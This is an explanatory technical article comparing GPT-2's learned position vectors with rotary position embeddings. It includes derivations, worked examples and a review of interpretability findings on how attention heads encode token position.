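# Rotary position embeddings and learned absolute positions: how attention heads encode position

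## How learned position vectors and rotary embeddings tell attention about position

The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in parallel. Its central operation, attention, compares tokens with each other, but the comparison itself doesn't depend on their order. Designers therefore add a position encoding, which supplies the order. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learns a vector for each position and adds it to the input at that position. Most later models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate certain vectors inside every attention head by an angle proportional to the token's position.

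The type of position encoding affects how a particular head works. In GPT-2, a head that always attends to the previous token relies on learned position vectors to find it. Rotary models don't have these vectors, so a head with the same behavior must find the previous token another way.

### What an attention head computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in terms of its residual stream, a vector for each token that starts as the token's embedding, which is a trained vector for that item of the vocabulary. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In the smallest GPT-2, it has 768 coordinates.

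An attention layer contains several heads, which add their outputs to the stream independently. Each head moves information from one token's stream to another's. It multiplies each token's stream by three trained matrices to produce a shorter query, key and value vector for that token. To compute how much the token at position m takes from the token at position n, the head multiplies the query at m and the key at n coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. This dot product, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates in the query, is the attention score.

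The softmax function then exponentiates all the scores for one query and divides each result by their sum. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Queries and keys determine these weights, and therefore where the head takes information from. The head uses the weights to average the values, which contain the information itself, and a final matrix writes the average into the stream of the token at m.

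Adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, so only the differences between the keys' scores matter. The weights must also sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. The weight then often goes to an attention sink, which is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention regardless of the text. *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) shows a head with two sinks in Phi-1, a small Microsoft model. One is an end-of-text marker and the other is the first line break.

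A language model predicts the next token, so it must not have access to that token when making the prediction. The causal mask therefore lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In formulas, the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes its weight zero after the softmax. OpenAI's GPT-2 code (copy hosted on DagsHub) subtracts ten billion instead.

Without a mask or position encoding, attention has no information about token order. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses this as an identity in which shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. The causal mask removes this property because a late token has more tokens to attend to than an early one. Attention that gets order from the mask alone, with neither position vectors nor rotation, is called no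 positional encoding (NoPE). The mask provides direction but only rough information about distance.

### GPT-2's learned positions and the four terms of the score

GPT-2 has a table of 1,024 trained vectors, one for each position in its context, and each vector is as long as the residual stream. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, doubled the context length from the first GPT's 512. One line of the code looks up the token's vector and the position's vector and adds them, and no later step in the model adds position again. In the smallest GPT-2, the table holds 1,024 × 768 = 786,432 trained numbers. It has no row for a 1,025th token, so a model of this kind cannot encode a position beyond its trained length, as Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) point out in *Train Short, Test Long*.

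Because the stream contains a token part and a position part, every score contains both as well. Write t for a token vector and p for a position vector, and fold the head's query and key matrices into a single matrix W. In the first layer, before scaling, the score between a query at m and a key at n is

(tₘ + pₘ)ᵀ W (tₙ + pₙ) = tₘᵀWtₙ + tₘᵀWpₙ + pₘᵀWtₙ + pₘᵀWpₙ

where the raised T marks the dot product. Read from left to right, the terms do the following.

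- Content-content, tₘᵀWtₙ, measures how well the two tokens match, wherever they stand. A pronoun could score highly with names through this term.
- Content-position, tₘᵀWpₙ, lets a particular token favor keys at particular places. A comma could always attend to position 0.
- Position-content, pₘᵀWtₙ, lets queries at a particular place favor particular tokens.
- Position-position, pₘᵀWpₙ, does not involve the text at all. Once training ends it is a fixed grid of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers, and a rule such as "attend to the token before" can sit entirely inside it, as a high number wherever n = m − 1.

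The architecture doesn't make the position-position term depend on distance. Position 5 attending to position 4 and position 900 attending to position 899 have separate entries, and training has to make them match. Training can't set each of the million entries freely, because a head in the smallest GPT-2 works with only 64 coordinates, but the architecture doesn't force any two of them to agree.

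*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced rotary embeddings, uses the same expansion to sort earlier position schemes, most of which replace or drop one of the terms. It also cites a study by Ke and colleagues, which examined the two mixed terms and found little correlation between absolute positions and words. If that held generally, most of the useful contribution would come from the two pure terms. But the study is evidence only about the models it examined, and does not settle whether the same is true of a given head in GPT-2.

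The expansion is a simplification even in the first layer. GPT-2 normalizes the stream before each head uses it, which rescales the token and position parts together by a factor that depends on their sum. It also adds trained constants, called biases, to queries and keys. The key bias doesn't change the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to all of a query's scores and the softmax cancels it. The query bias does change them, because it raises the scores of some keys above others whatever the query token is. In deeper layers, the stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers, which may not split into a token part and a position part.

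Elhage and colleagues explain in a footnote how a head with only absolute positions could prefer a fixed distance. If the position vectors trace out sines and cosines, either by design or as a result of training, moving along by one position amounts to a rotation. W can then select any distance by rotating the relevant coordinates by the right amount. They add that the explanation is straightforward for a rotary model because the rotation is built in.

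### Deriving the rotary score

Su and colleagues required the dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n to depend only on the two tokens' vectors and on m − n. They first solved this for vectors with two coordinates, where each vector has a length and a direction. Setting m = n shows that a solution can leave the lengths unchanged, so that position affects only the directions. Comparing each position with the next then shows that the added angle must grow by a constant step. The solution therefore rotates the vector of a token at position m by the angle mθ, where θ is a fixed number.

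Write R(a) for the rotation by an angle a, which sends a point (x, y) to (x cos a − y sin a, x sin a + y cos a). The model replaces the query q at position m by R(mθ)q and the key k at position n by R(nθ)k. Their dot product is

(R(mθ)q)ᵀ (R(nθ)k) = qᵀ R(−mθ) R(nθ) k = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k

The first step holds because transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and the second because the angles of successive rotations in a plane add up. The result therefore depends on m and n only through the offset d = m − n, the distance in tokens from the query back to the key.

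EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* explains the same point without algebra. If both tokens move along the text by the same number of places, both vectors turn by the same extra angle, so the angle between them and their dot product stay the same. A rotated query by itself still depends on its absolute position, which Li warns is commonly misunderstood. That dependence cancels only when the query's dot product with a rotated key is taken.

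The score takes a more useful form if one remembers that the dot product of two vectors in a plane equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Let φ be the angle from the key to the query before any rotation. Rotation changes that angle by θd, so

score of one pair = A cos(θd + φ), with A = |q| |k|

The amplitude A sets how much the pair can contribute. The phase φ sets which offsets it favors, since the cosine peaks wherever θd + φ is a whole number of turns. Jonasson applies this form to a head's average query and average key to see which distances the head prefers, but it also holds for any single query and key. Position enters only through θd. A and φ depend on the query and key, which the head computes from the residual stream, so they can differ from token to token.

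A real head has more than two coordinates, typically 64, 128 or 256. The model divides them into rotary pairs and rotates each pair at its own frequency, the angle in radians by which it turns per token. The contributions add up:

score(d) = Σᵣ Aᵣ cos(θᵣd + φᵣ)

and the model divides the sum by the square root of the head's size as before. Which coordinates make up a pair is a convention. Su and colleagues pair neighbors, while some widely used code pairs the first half of the vector with the second half. Some designs use partial rotation, in which the model rotates only some of the head's coordinates: Phi-1 rotates 32 of 64. The remaining coordinates contribute an ordinary dot product, the same at every offset, as if their frequency were zero.

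### A worked example

Suppose one pair has frequency θ = 1, a query q = (2, 1) and a key k = (1, 3). Before rotation, their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. Their lengths are √5 and √10, so the amplitude is √50, or about 7.07. The query points 26.6 degrees above the horizontal axis and the key 71.6 degrees, so φ is −45 degrees, or −0.785 radians.

With the query at position 7 and the key at position 5, rotating the query by 7 radians gives (0.851, 2.068), and rotating the key by 5 radians gives (3.160, −0.108). Their dot product is 2.689 − 0.223 = 2.466. Moving both tokens 100 places along, to positions 107 and 105, changes the rotated query to (1.781, 1.352) and the rotated key to (2.671, −1.693), but the dot product is still 4.756 − 2.290 = 2.466. The cosine form, 7.07 × cos(2 − 0.785), gives 2.466 directly.

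With the query and key held fixed, the score at other offsets is as follows.

| Offset in tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.00 | 6.91 | 2.47 | −4.24 | −7.05 | −3.38 | 3.40 | 7.05 |

This pair gives the previous token a higher score than the current token or the token two back. But it scores offset 7 slightly higher than offset 1, because seven radians is a little more than a full turn and the cosine repeats every turn. Adding a slower pair, with frequency 0.1, amplitude 5 and phase 0, corrects this by bringing the total to 11.88 at offset 1 and 10.88 at offset 7. A full head combines dozens of pairs in this way.

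The scores in the table rise and fall, and the score from a single pair never settles into a steady decline. Su and colleagues argued that the sum over many pairs tends to shrink as distance grows. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) dispute this claim in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*

### Frequencies and wavelengths

The frequencies are not trained. In a head with D rotated coordinates, pair number r (counting from 0) has the frequency

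θᵣ = base^(−2r/D)

where the base is a constant that the designers choose. Su and colleagues took 10,000 and the whole ladder of frequencies from the original transformer of 2017, which added fixed sine and cosine vectors to its input where GPT-2 adds trained ones. Pair 0 always turns by one radian per token, about 57 degrees, whatever the base. Each later pair is slower than the one before by a constant factor, and the slowest turns at roughly 1/base radians per token.

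Wavelengths are often easier to think about than frequencies. A pair's wavelength is the number of tokens it takes to complete one turn, or 2π divided by its frequency. For a head with 128 coordinates, all of them rotated, the 64 pairs span the following range.

| Pair | Wavelength at base 10,000 | Wavelength at base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 tokens | 6.3 tokens |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
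| 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 48 | 6,283 | about 118,000 |
| 63 (slowest) | about 54,000 | about 2.6 million |

Llama 3, Meta's 2024 family of models, uses a base of 500,000. Raising the base leaves the fastest rotation unchanged and slows the others, by more the slower they already were.

Wavelengths matter in relation to the length of text the model trained on. Li calculates how they compare for Llama 2, which has 128-dimensional heads, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. In that model, 92 of the 128 coordinates, or 46 of the 64 pairs, complete at least one full turn within the training length, and the other 18 pairs do not. With a base of 500,000 and the same training length, half of the pairs would not complete a full turn.

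Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns through only about 27 degrees at base 10,000 and little more than half a degree at base 500,000. Its cosine hardly changes, so it contributes nearly the same amount to the score for a key 10 tokens back as for one 4,000 tokens back, almost like an unrotated coordinate. A rotary head therefore has pairs ranging from those whose contribution changes sign within three or four tokens to those whose contribution barely depends on distance.

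In a Phi-1 attention head that Jonasson studied, one strong, slow pair rotates less than half a circle over the model's full 2,048-token context. Nearly all keys are at an angle to the average query that makes this pair lower their attention scores at every distance within the context. Of more than 800 tokens in Jonasson's test text, only two had keys that lined up with the query and produced a positive contribution. These two tokens were the attention sinks, and they drew a large share of the attention mainly because of their keys' direction rather than their position.

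### Where position sits in each kind of model

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's residual stream once, before the first layer, and every later component can read it. Position can therefore affect not only the queries and keys but also the values, the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, and the final step that turns the stream into a prediction. Because a value contains a trace of the position vector, a head can copy the fact that a token stood at position 12 into the stream of a later token, just as it can copy the token's identity.

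A rotary model rotates each head's queries and keys after computing them, in every layer, and adds no position vector to the stream. The rotated vectors are used only to compute the attention scores. The model does not rotate the values; in EleutherAI's published code, the function that applies the rotation takes only queries and keys. Li gives the usual rationale, that position should influence which tokens a head attends to but not the content it retrieves from them. Press and colleagues point out that if the values carry no position information, the attention layer's output carries no explicit position information either.

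A rotary model adds no position vector to the residual stream for its components to read. Absolute position can still reach the stream indirectly, for instance through the causal mask.

The two schemes also combine position with content differently. Su and colleagues call the older approach additive and their own multiplicative. In GPT-2, the position-position term contributes to the score regardless of the tokens, so it can give a head a purely positional preference. The rotary score has no such term, because rotation only turns the queries and keys that the head has already computed from the stream. A rotary head can attend by distance and ignore the text only if, in at least some strong pairs, its queries are nearly the same for every token and so are its keys. Then A and φ are constants and the score depends only on d. Some rotary models, including Phi-1, add trained biases to queries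 and keys, which supply a constant part directly. In a rotary model, the key bias no longer cancels in the softmax, because the rotation makes its effect vary with the key's position.

In return, a rotary head treats a given offset the same way everywhere in the text. If the unrotated query and key are the same, an offset of 1 produces the same attention score at position 900 as at position 5. GPT-2 has to learn this regularity and may learn it imperfectly.

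### Origins, alternatives and present use

Jianlin Su, of the company Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen, developed rotary embeddings in a series of blog posts in early 2021, and the RoFormer paper followed in April. The method already had a following among Chinese researchers when EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, described it in English the same month. EleutherAI also compared it with the alternatives in models of about 1.4 billion parameters. Rotary embeddings reached a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.173, against 2.240 for learned absolute positions, and learned roughly 30% faster. The extra computation slowed training by 1 to 3%. These short training runs don't settle how the methods compare in today's models, but they help explain why others adopted rotary embeddings quickly. In a later post, EleutherAI named GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, PaLM and LLaMA among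 the models that had popularized the method.

In August 2021, Press and colleagues published an alternative called attention with linear biases (ALiBi). It multiplies the distance between query and key by a fixed slope, which differs from head to head, and subtracts the result from their attention score. It uses no position vectors or rotation. BLOOM, a large multilingual model from 2022, uses ALiBi.

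Li's survey of published models, current to August 2026, finds that most open models of the GPT type have used rotary embeddings since 2022. Several recent ones divide each head into a rotated and an unrotated part. GLM-5, for example, has 64 rotated coordinates and 192 unrotated ones per head. Kimi K3 adds no explicit position encoding to its queries and keys. Its information about order comes from a different kind of layer, in which older information decays as the text goes on. GPT-4's method is not publicly known, because OpenAI did not disclose the architecture. Li also cautions that "uses RoPE" is an incomplete description of a model, because the base, the number of rotated coordinates and any rescaling for longer texts all change how its heads behave.

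## What researchers found about position in GPT-2

GPT-2's position vectors are trained weights, so anyone can download the table and study it without running the model. Most of the studies date from 2020 to 2025. It helps to know what kind of finding a study reports before asking whether that finding applies to another model.

As a statement about behavior, "GPT-2 has a previous-token head" means that, when the model runs, each token in one attention head puts most of its attention weight on the token before it. A statement about the algorithm would give the steps that produce this pattern, and a statement about weights would identify the trained numbers that carry out those steps. Two models can produce the same behavior through different steps, or carry out the same steps with different weights.

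Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, draw a similar distinction between functional, algorithmic and implementation similarity, which they compare to Marr's levels of analysis in neuroscience. They also list representational similarity, which concerns the information a model's vectors contain. A finding about representations concerns weights if the vector is a trained parameter, as GPT-2's position vectors are, and behavior if someone measured the vector while the model ran.

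### The position vectors form a helix

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, tested whether learned position vectors encode their own order. They fitted a linear regression to predict a position's number from its vector, using the first 512 positions and testing on held-out vectors. The average error was 1.03 tokens for GPT-2, 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT. RoBERTa and BERT also learn their position vectors, but they predict missing words from the text on both sides. A classifier given two of GPT-2's vectors got their order wrong 1.56% of the time. Wang and Chen attribute the difference between the models to the training task, because a model with context on both sides can often rely on nearby words and needs exact positions less.

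In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), Adam Yedidia applied principal component analysis to the model's position vectors. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the smallest GPT-2, three directions account for about 90% of the variance. Plotted along these three, the vectors trace a helix, a curve that circles an axis while moving along it. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) also credits Scherlis with observing the helix in 2022.

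Yedidia examined nine GPT-2 models, OpenAI's four sizes and five that Stanford researchers had retrained, and found a clear helix in all except GPT-2 XL, the largest. The Stanford helices have more loops and are less smooth, so the general shape recurs across training runs but its details vary. In OpenAI's models, the first 100 or so positions lie further apart and stray from the curve. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* shows the same helix in a much smaller network.

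Three directions do not capture all of the position information in GPT-2. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) estimates that the position component of GPT-2's residual stream has about 15 significant dimensions at the input and 9 to 14 in later layers.

Elhage and colleagues' explanation of how a head can prefer a fixed distance carries over to a helix, with a shift added to the rotation. Write the point for position m as

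(r cos ωm, r sin ωm, hm)

where r is the radius, ω the turn per token and h the rise per token. Going back one token rotates the first two coordinates by −ω and subtracts h from the third. Neither operation depends on m, so one fixed matrix and one fixed shift turn any position's vector into its predecessor's. GPT-2's curve is only roughly a helix, and the map is constant only to that extent.

The circular part of the helix allows the attention score to peak at a chosen distance. If the positions lay on a straight line, a step back would be even simpler, just a shift. But the score for a given query would then rise or fall steadily along the line, so the highest score would always be at one end.

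Researchers found the helix in GPT-2's learned position embedding weights. Its shape alone doesn't show whether any attention head uses it to get from one position to an earlier one.

### A worked example on a circle

Suppose a model has eight positions, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that position n has the vector (cos 45n°, sin 45n°). Ignore the tokens and let the query-key matrix W be 10 R(45°), a rotation by one step multiplied by 10. The position-position term of the score is then

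pₘᵀWpₙ = 10 cos(45° × (m − n − 1))

which is highest when n = m − 1. For a query at position 3, the causal mask leaves four keys. Without the usual division by the square root of the head's size, they score as follows.

| Key position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position vector | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Score | 0 | 7.07 | 10 | 7.07 |
| Attention weight | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

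The previous token gets 90% of the attention. The same matrix works for every other query, because the score depends only on the distance.

This design becomes fragile when the circle turns slowly. If a full turn takes 200 tokens, one step is only 1.8 degrees, and the previous token scores higher than its two neighbors by 0.05% of the peak. The multiplier would have to be about 5,900 instead of 10 to restore the lead shown in the table.

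A different rotation separates neighbors much better. With W = R(−90°), the score at offset d is −sin(1.8° × d), which is 0 for the current token, −0.031 for the previous one and −0.063 for the one before that. Neighboring scores differ by about 64 times as much as they did around the peak. But the current token scores higher than the tokens just before it, so the head needs some other way to exclude it.

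### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

In August 2023, Yedidia published an analysis of previous-token heads in the smallest GPT-2 and found that the early ones work in this second way. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so L4H11 is the twelfth head in the fifth layer. On average, 69 of the model's 144 heads give the previous token more attention than the token at any other offset, which makes them previous-token heads by a loose definition. Compared with all other tokens combined, L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention, and L4H11 about a hundred times as much.

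Yedidia tested whether these heads compare entries in the position table by averaging the table's rows in groups of ten, so that ten neighboring positions had identical vectors. This hardly changed the model's output or the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. In a second test, Yedidia left the table alone but prevented every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, which disrupted L4H11. The exact order of nearby tokens must therefore reach L4H11 through earlier attention layers, where the causal mask provides a direction.

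Yedidia isolated the position information available to later heads by running prompts that repeated one token 1,024 times and subtracting the average from the residual stream. The remainder depends only on position and again forms a helix, in nearly the same three dimensions as the original but along a different curve. Early heads appear to write this second signal. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies four heads in layer 1 (L1H2, L1H3, L1H8 and L1H10) and one in layer 2 (L2H7) that re-encode the query's position.

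L2H2 uses the signal in three steps.

1. Near the query, its scores rise with position, so later keys score higher.
2. The causal mask removes all keys after the query, which leaves the current token and the previous one near the top.
3. The head gives a lower score to any key whose token matches the query's own. This eliminates the current token, and the previous token wins.

The third step implies that the head will mistakenly suppress both the current token and the previous one when they are the same word. Yedidia did see the previous-token pattern fail at such repetitions, even in L4H11.

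L4H11 works differently. Its scores have a distinct peak at the previous token before the mask applies. Averaging the second position signal in groups of ten just before each head badly disrupted L2H2's pattern but had very little effect on L4H11's. Yedidia concluded that L4H11 mainly combines what earlier previous-token heads, including L2H2 and L3H3, have written into the residual stream.

Other heads depend on L4H11. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, so its keys must record which token came before. An earlier head can supply this record, an arrangement called K-composition. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which maps the links between GPT-2's heads, ranks L4H11 as the strongest K-composition source for all five induction heads. Yedidia had already tested the connection directly, using a prompt that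 GPT-2 continued with "turtle" at 99% probability. Redirecting L4H11's attention and doubling its output changed the top prediction to "pirate", at 65%. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output changed little, perhaps because other previous-token heads still supplied the correct record.

Song and Zhong looked at the position part of the score across the whole model. In more than 43% of heads, it is highest at the current token for over 80% of positions, counting only the keys that the mask allows. This is compatible with Yedidia's account but doesn't confirm it. Because the mask hides later tokens, a score that keeps rising past the current token would give the same result as one that peaks there.

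Yedidia describes an algorithm for L2H2. The interventions support it more strongly than the attention plots do, although the published examples come from a handful of prompts. The finding that L4H11 attends to the previous token only describes behavior, so it would hold even if the proposed steps were wrong.

### Position and token vectors hardly overlap

Adding position vectors to token vectors could make the two hard to tell apart unless they point in unrelated directions. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured the cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The highest value for any token and position was 0.15.

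That figure is weaker evidence of a learned separation than it looks, because two random vectors with 768 coordinates are usually nearly perpendicular anyway. Yedidia's plots are better evidence because they show that the token vectors have little of their length in the three main dimensions of the position table.

Song and Zhong studied the deeper layers, where neither original table is directly visible. They ran GPT-2 on 6,400 text sequences and averaged the residual stream over texts at each position to get a position component. They then averaged it over positions in each text to get a context component, which reflects the text's topic. The cosine similarity between the two components was about 0.04 to 0.05, compared with roughly 0.1 for a random baseline.

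The position component is also large in most of the model's layers. After subtracting the overall average, Song and Zhong measured the greatest extent of the position vectors in any single direction and divided it by that of the whole stream. On web text, the ratio was still 0.97 after eight layers and fell to 0.075 after the twelfth. They suggest that the last layer no longer needs position because its output is used directly for prediction.

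The near-right angles between the two tables are a property of the model's weights, while Song and Zhong's averages describe its behavior when it runs on text. Their topic averages also differ from token vectors.

### Stable lengths and layer normalization

Gibson also found that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. This matters for layer normalization, the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before each head. Leaving aside trained constants, the first layer divides the sum of token vector t and position vector p by a number proportional to its length. If the two are at right angles, that length is

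|t + p| = √(|t|² + |p|²)

If |p| is the same everywhere, the length depends only on the token, and a word's content signal isn't weakened at positions with longer position vectors. Gibson argues that stable lengths limit this mixing of position and content. The measurements are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show that training produced stable lengths for this reason.

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated the variance of the coordinates in each of GPT-2's position vectors, which determines how much the vector contributes to the normalization. The variance is nearly constant except at position 0, where it is very high, and at position 1,023, where it is very low. They suspect that the last vector is undertrained because it would only help predict a 1,025th token, which the training sequences never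 included. That would also explain why the last point lies off the helix.

Position 0 often serves as GPT-2's attention sink. Kamoda and colleagues propose that its high variance creates the sink in the first layer because normalization shrinks a negative score toward zero, which can raise it above the others. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes a different contribution in layers 4 to 11. In these layers, the key from the first position vector points in much the same direction as the query bias, while keys from other position vectors tend to point away from it. This favors position 0 regardless of the query's token.

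The lengths and these alignments are properties of GPT-2's weights. They produce an attention sink when the model processes text, and the sink's strength varies with the head and the length of the text.

### First-layer attention to nearby tokens

Kamoda and colleagues also used the weights to explain why first-layer heads favor nearby tokens. They expanded the attention score into six terms, adding two for the query bias to the four from tokens and positions. Only two of the six involve position without any token vector. Let b be the query bias after it passes through the key matrix, and σ the normalization scale at each position. The position part of the score is then

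b · pₙ / σₙ + pₘᵀWpₙ / (σₘσₙ)

The first term doesn't depend on the query and rises almost steadily as the key's position n increases. Since the mask removes all later keys, the nearest remaining ones score highest, much as they do under ALiBi. The second term rises and falls in waves, but it is also high near the query. After the softmax, their sum puts most of the weight on the nearest tokens, and the waves almost disappear. Kamoda and colleagues worked this out without running the model on any text.

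They then compared the prediction with real attention on web text, for queries at position 500. Head 7 matched it well, but head 1 mostly attended to the current token because its content-content term overwhelms its position-position term. The content-content term ranges from about −50 to 100, while the position-position term mostly lies between −40 and 0. The position terms alone can therefore predict a head's attention only when content doesn't dominate.

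In the same study, Kamoda and colleagues removed each of the six terms in turn for heads 1 and 7 and measured how much the attention weights changed. Removing either of the two mixed terms had relatively little effect. This agrees with the low correlation between words and absolute positions that Ke and colleagues reported for other models.

*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* (2025) finds that first-layer heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens, while the attention of heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 fades over about 50 tokens. *Positional kernels of attention heads* (2025) adds that these patterns are nearly the same at every query position and depend only weakly on the query's token. GPT-2 has therefore learned much of this consistency across positions, which its architecture does not enforce.

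The classification of heads by reach describes their behavior, while the six-term expansion describes weights and fully explains behavior only for heads like head 7.

### Features and neurons that respond to position

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024) examines a sparse autoencoder trained on the input to the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. About 50 of its 24,576 features respond to position, and almost none respond to both position and token. Most of these positional features cover a range of neighboring positions, but the first few positions have their own features.

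The figure of 50 is specific to that autoencoder, which was trained only on the first 128 positions. Beyond them, the position features responded as if the tokens came much earlier in the text, and the reconstruction failed. Position and token features are also easiest to separate cleanly at this point in the model, because the residual stream is just the sum of entries from two trained tables. The result is therefore essentially about the model's weights.

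Researchers have also found individual neurons in the feed-forward layers whose activity depends on position. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that behave alike in five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points. In one copy, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their threshold for similarity across the copies. Some of these neurons, mostly in layers 0 to 2, respond to absolute position regardless of the text. The paper illustrates more than 20 of them. Gurnee and colleagues found this surprising because the position table could have supplied the same signal directly.

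Their method came from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which studied OPT, a family of Meta models with learned position vectors and between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if the token's position gave enough information about whether the neuron was active or inactive (mutual information above 0.05). In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off over particular ranges of positions that together cover the whole context. Oscillating neurons like these were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters. The larger models had none and relied on less exact patterns.

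Voita and colleagues then trained two small models, one with position vectors and one without. Both models developed positional neurons, but only the model with position vectors developed oscillating neurons, which appeared late in training. The causal mask alone can therefore be enough to produce a positional neuron, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has learned position vectors.

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020) reports a similar comparison for RoBERTa, which has no causal mask. Two of RoBERTa's stream coordinates have unusually large values and contribute most to predicting a token's position. A RoBERTa trained without position vectors had no such outliers, but it predicted text very poorly, with a perplexity (lower is better) of 354.0, against 4.3 with them. It may have lacked the outliers partly because it had learned so little.

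These neuron studies all measure activity while a model runs, so they show which neurons vary with position but not what later layers do with that signal.

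## Checking how a given model encodes position

All four sizes of GPT-2 add position in the same way, so the studies above could assume this design. Rotary models differ in several settings, and assuming the wrong ones can lead to a believable but false description of an attention head. Developers publish most of these settings in a configuration file alongside the model's weights, but some appear only in the code.

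### The base and rescaled frequencies

Hugging Face's Transformers, a library many researchers use to load open models, lists the rotary base as "rope_theta". According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Rotary Embedding*, if a saved configuration omits this entry, the library uses the model's default, typically 10,000. A model can therefore use rotary embeddings even if its configuration doesn't list a base.

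The base can also vary between layers of the same model. An example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives Google's Gemma 3 a base of 1,000,000 in layers that attend to the whole text and 10,000 in layers that attend only to nearby tokens. With the wrong base, every pair except the fastest gets the wrong frequency.

Developers often rescale the frequencies so that a model can handle longer texts than it was first trained on. The simplest method divides every frequency by the same factor. YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, slows the slowest pairs by the full factor and uses a blend of the original and slowed frequencies for the pairs in between. Oakland University's *YARN vs RoPE* gives the example of extending a model from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, a factor of 4. A pair with a wavelength of 20,000 tokens would then have one of 80,000, while a pair with a wavelength of 10 would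 keep it. The "llama3" setting works in a similar way, as OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.rope* shows. YaRN also adjusts the size of the attention scores. NVIDIA's *rope_utils* applies YaRN in an implementation of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models.

After rescaling, pairs with the same number can rotate at different speeds in a model and its long-context version. It is therefore safer to report a pair's wavelength as well as its number, and to read the frequencies from the loaded model instead of calculating them from the base. Some models, such as those in *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), learn their frequencies during training, so the base alone doesn't give the final values.

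### Which coordinates rotate

The fraction of rotated coordinates varies by model. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026) lists 25% for GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia, 40% for Phi-2, 50% for GLM-4.5, and 100% for Llama and most Qwen models.

Unrotated coordinates contribute equally at every offset, so they can match content at any distance without error. A slow rotary pair only approximates this. In a 128-coordinate head with a base of 10,000, the slowest pair turns by about 66 degrees over 10,000 tokens, which reduces a perfect match to 40% of its original score. Pythia leaves some coordinates in each head unrotated, so a head can keep content matching entirely separate from rotation. This isn't possible in a fully rotated Llama head, so an analyst has to find out which pairs it uses for content.

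Khan and colleagues also trained models of about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of text, varying the fraction of coordinates that were rotated. Rotating 10% of the coordinates gave nearly the same final loss as rotating all of them. Rotating none, or only two per head, gave a higher loss. With 8,192-token sequences, the 10% model began to do slightly worse than models with larger fractions. These results explain why developers can use partial rotation, but models with equal loss may still have heads that work differently.

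The fraction of coordinates that rotate doesn't determine the frequencies on its own. In ordinary partial rotation, the D in the frequency formula is the number of rotated coordinates, so even a small rotated part has the full range from fast to slow. The global layers of Gemma 4, Google's 2026 model family, attend to the whole text and instead use p-RoPE, which Barbero and colleagues proposed. In these layers, D is the full size of the head, and only the fastest 25% of pairs rotate. This is explicit in the *gemma4_rope* code in vLLM, a program for running language models.

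In the global heads of Gemma 4 31B, which have 512 coordinates and a base of 1,000,000, the slowest rotating pair has a wavelength of about 190 tokens. Ordinary partial rotation with the same base and fraction would make it about 5 million tokens. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) avoids slow rotation more simply, by rotating 64 coordinates with a base of 100, which makes the longest wavelength about 540 tokens.

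### Which coordinates belong together

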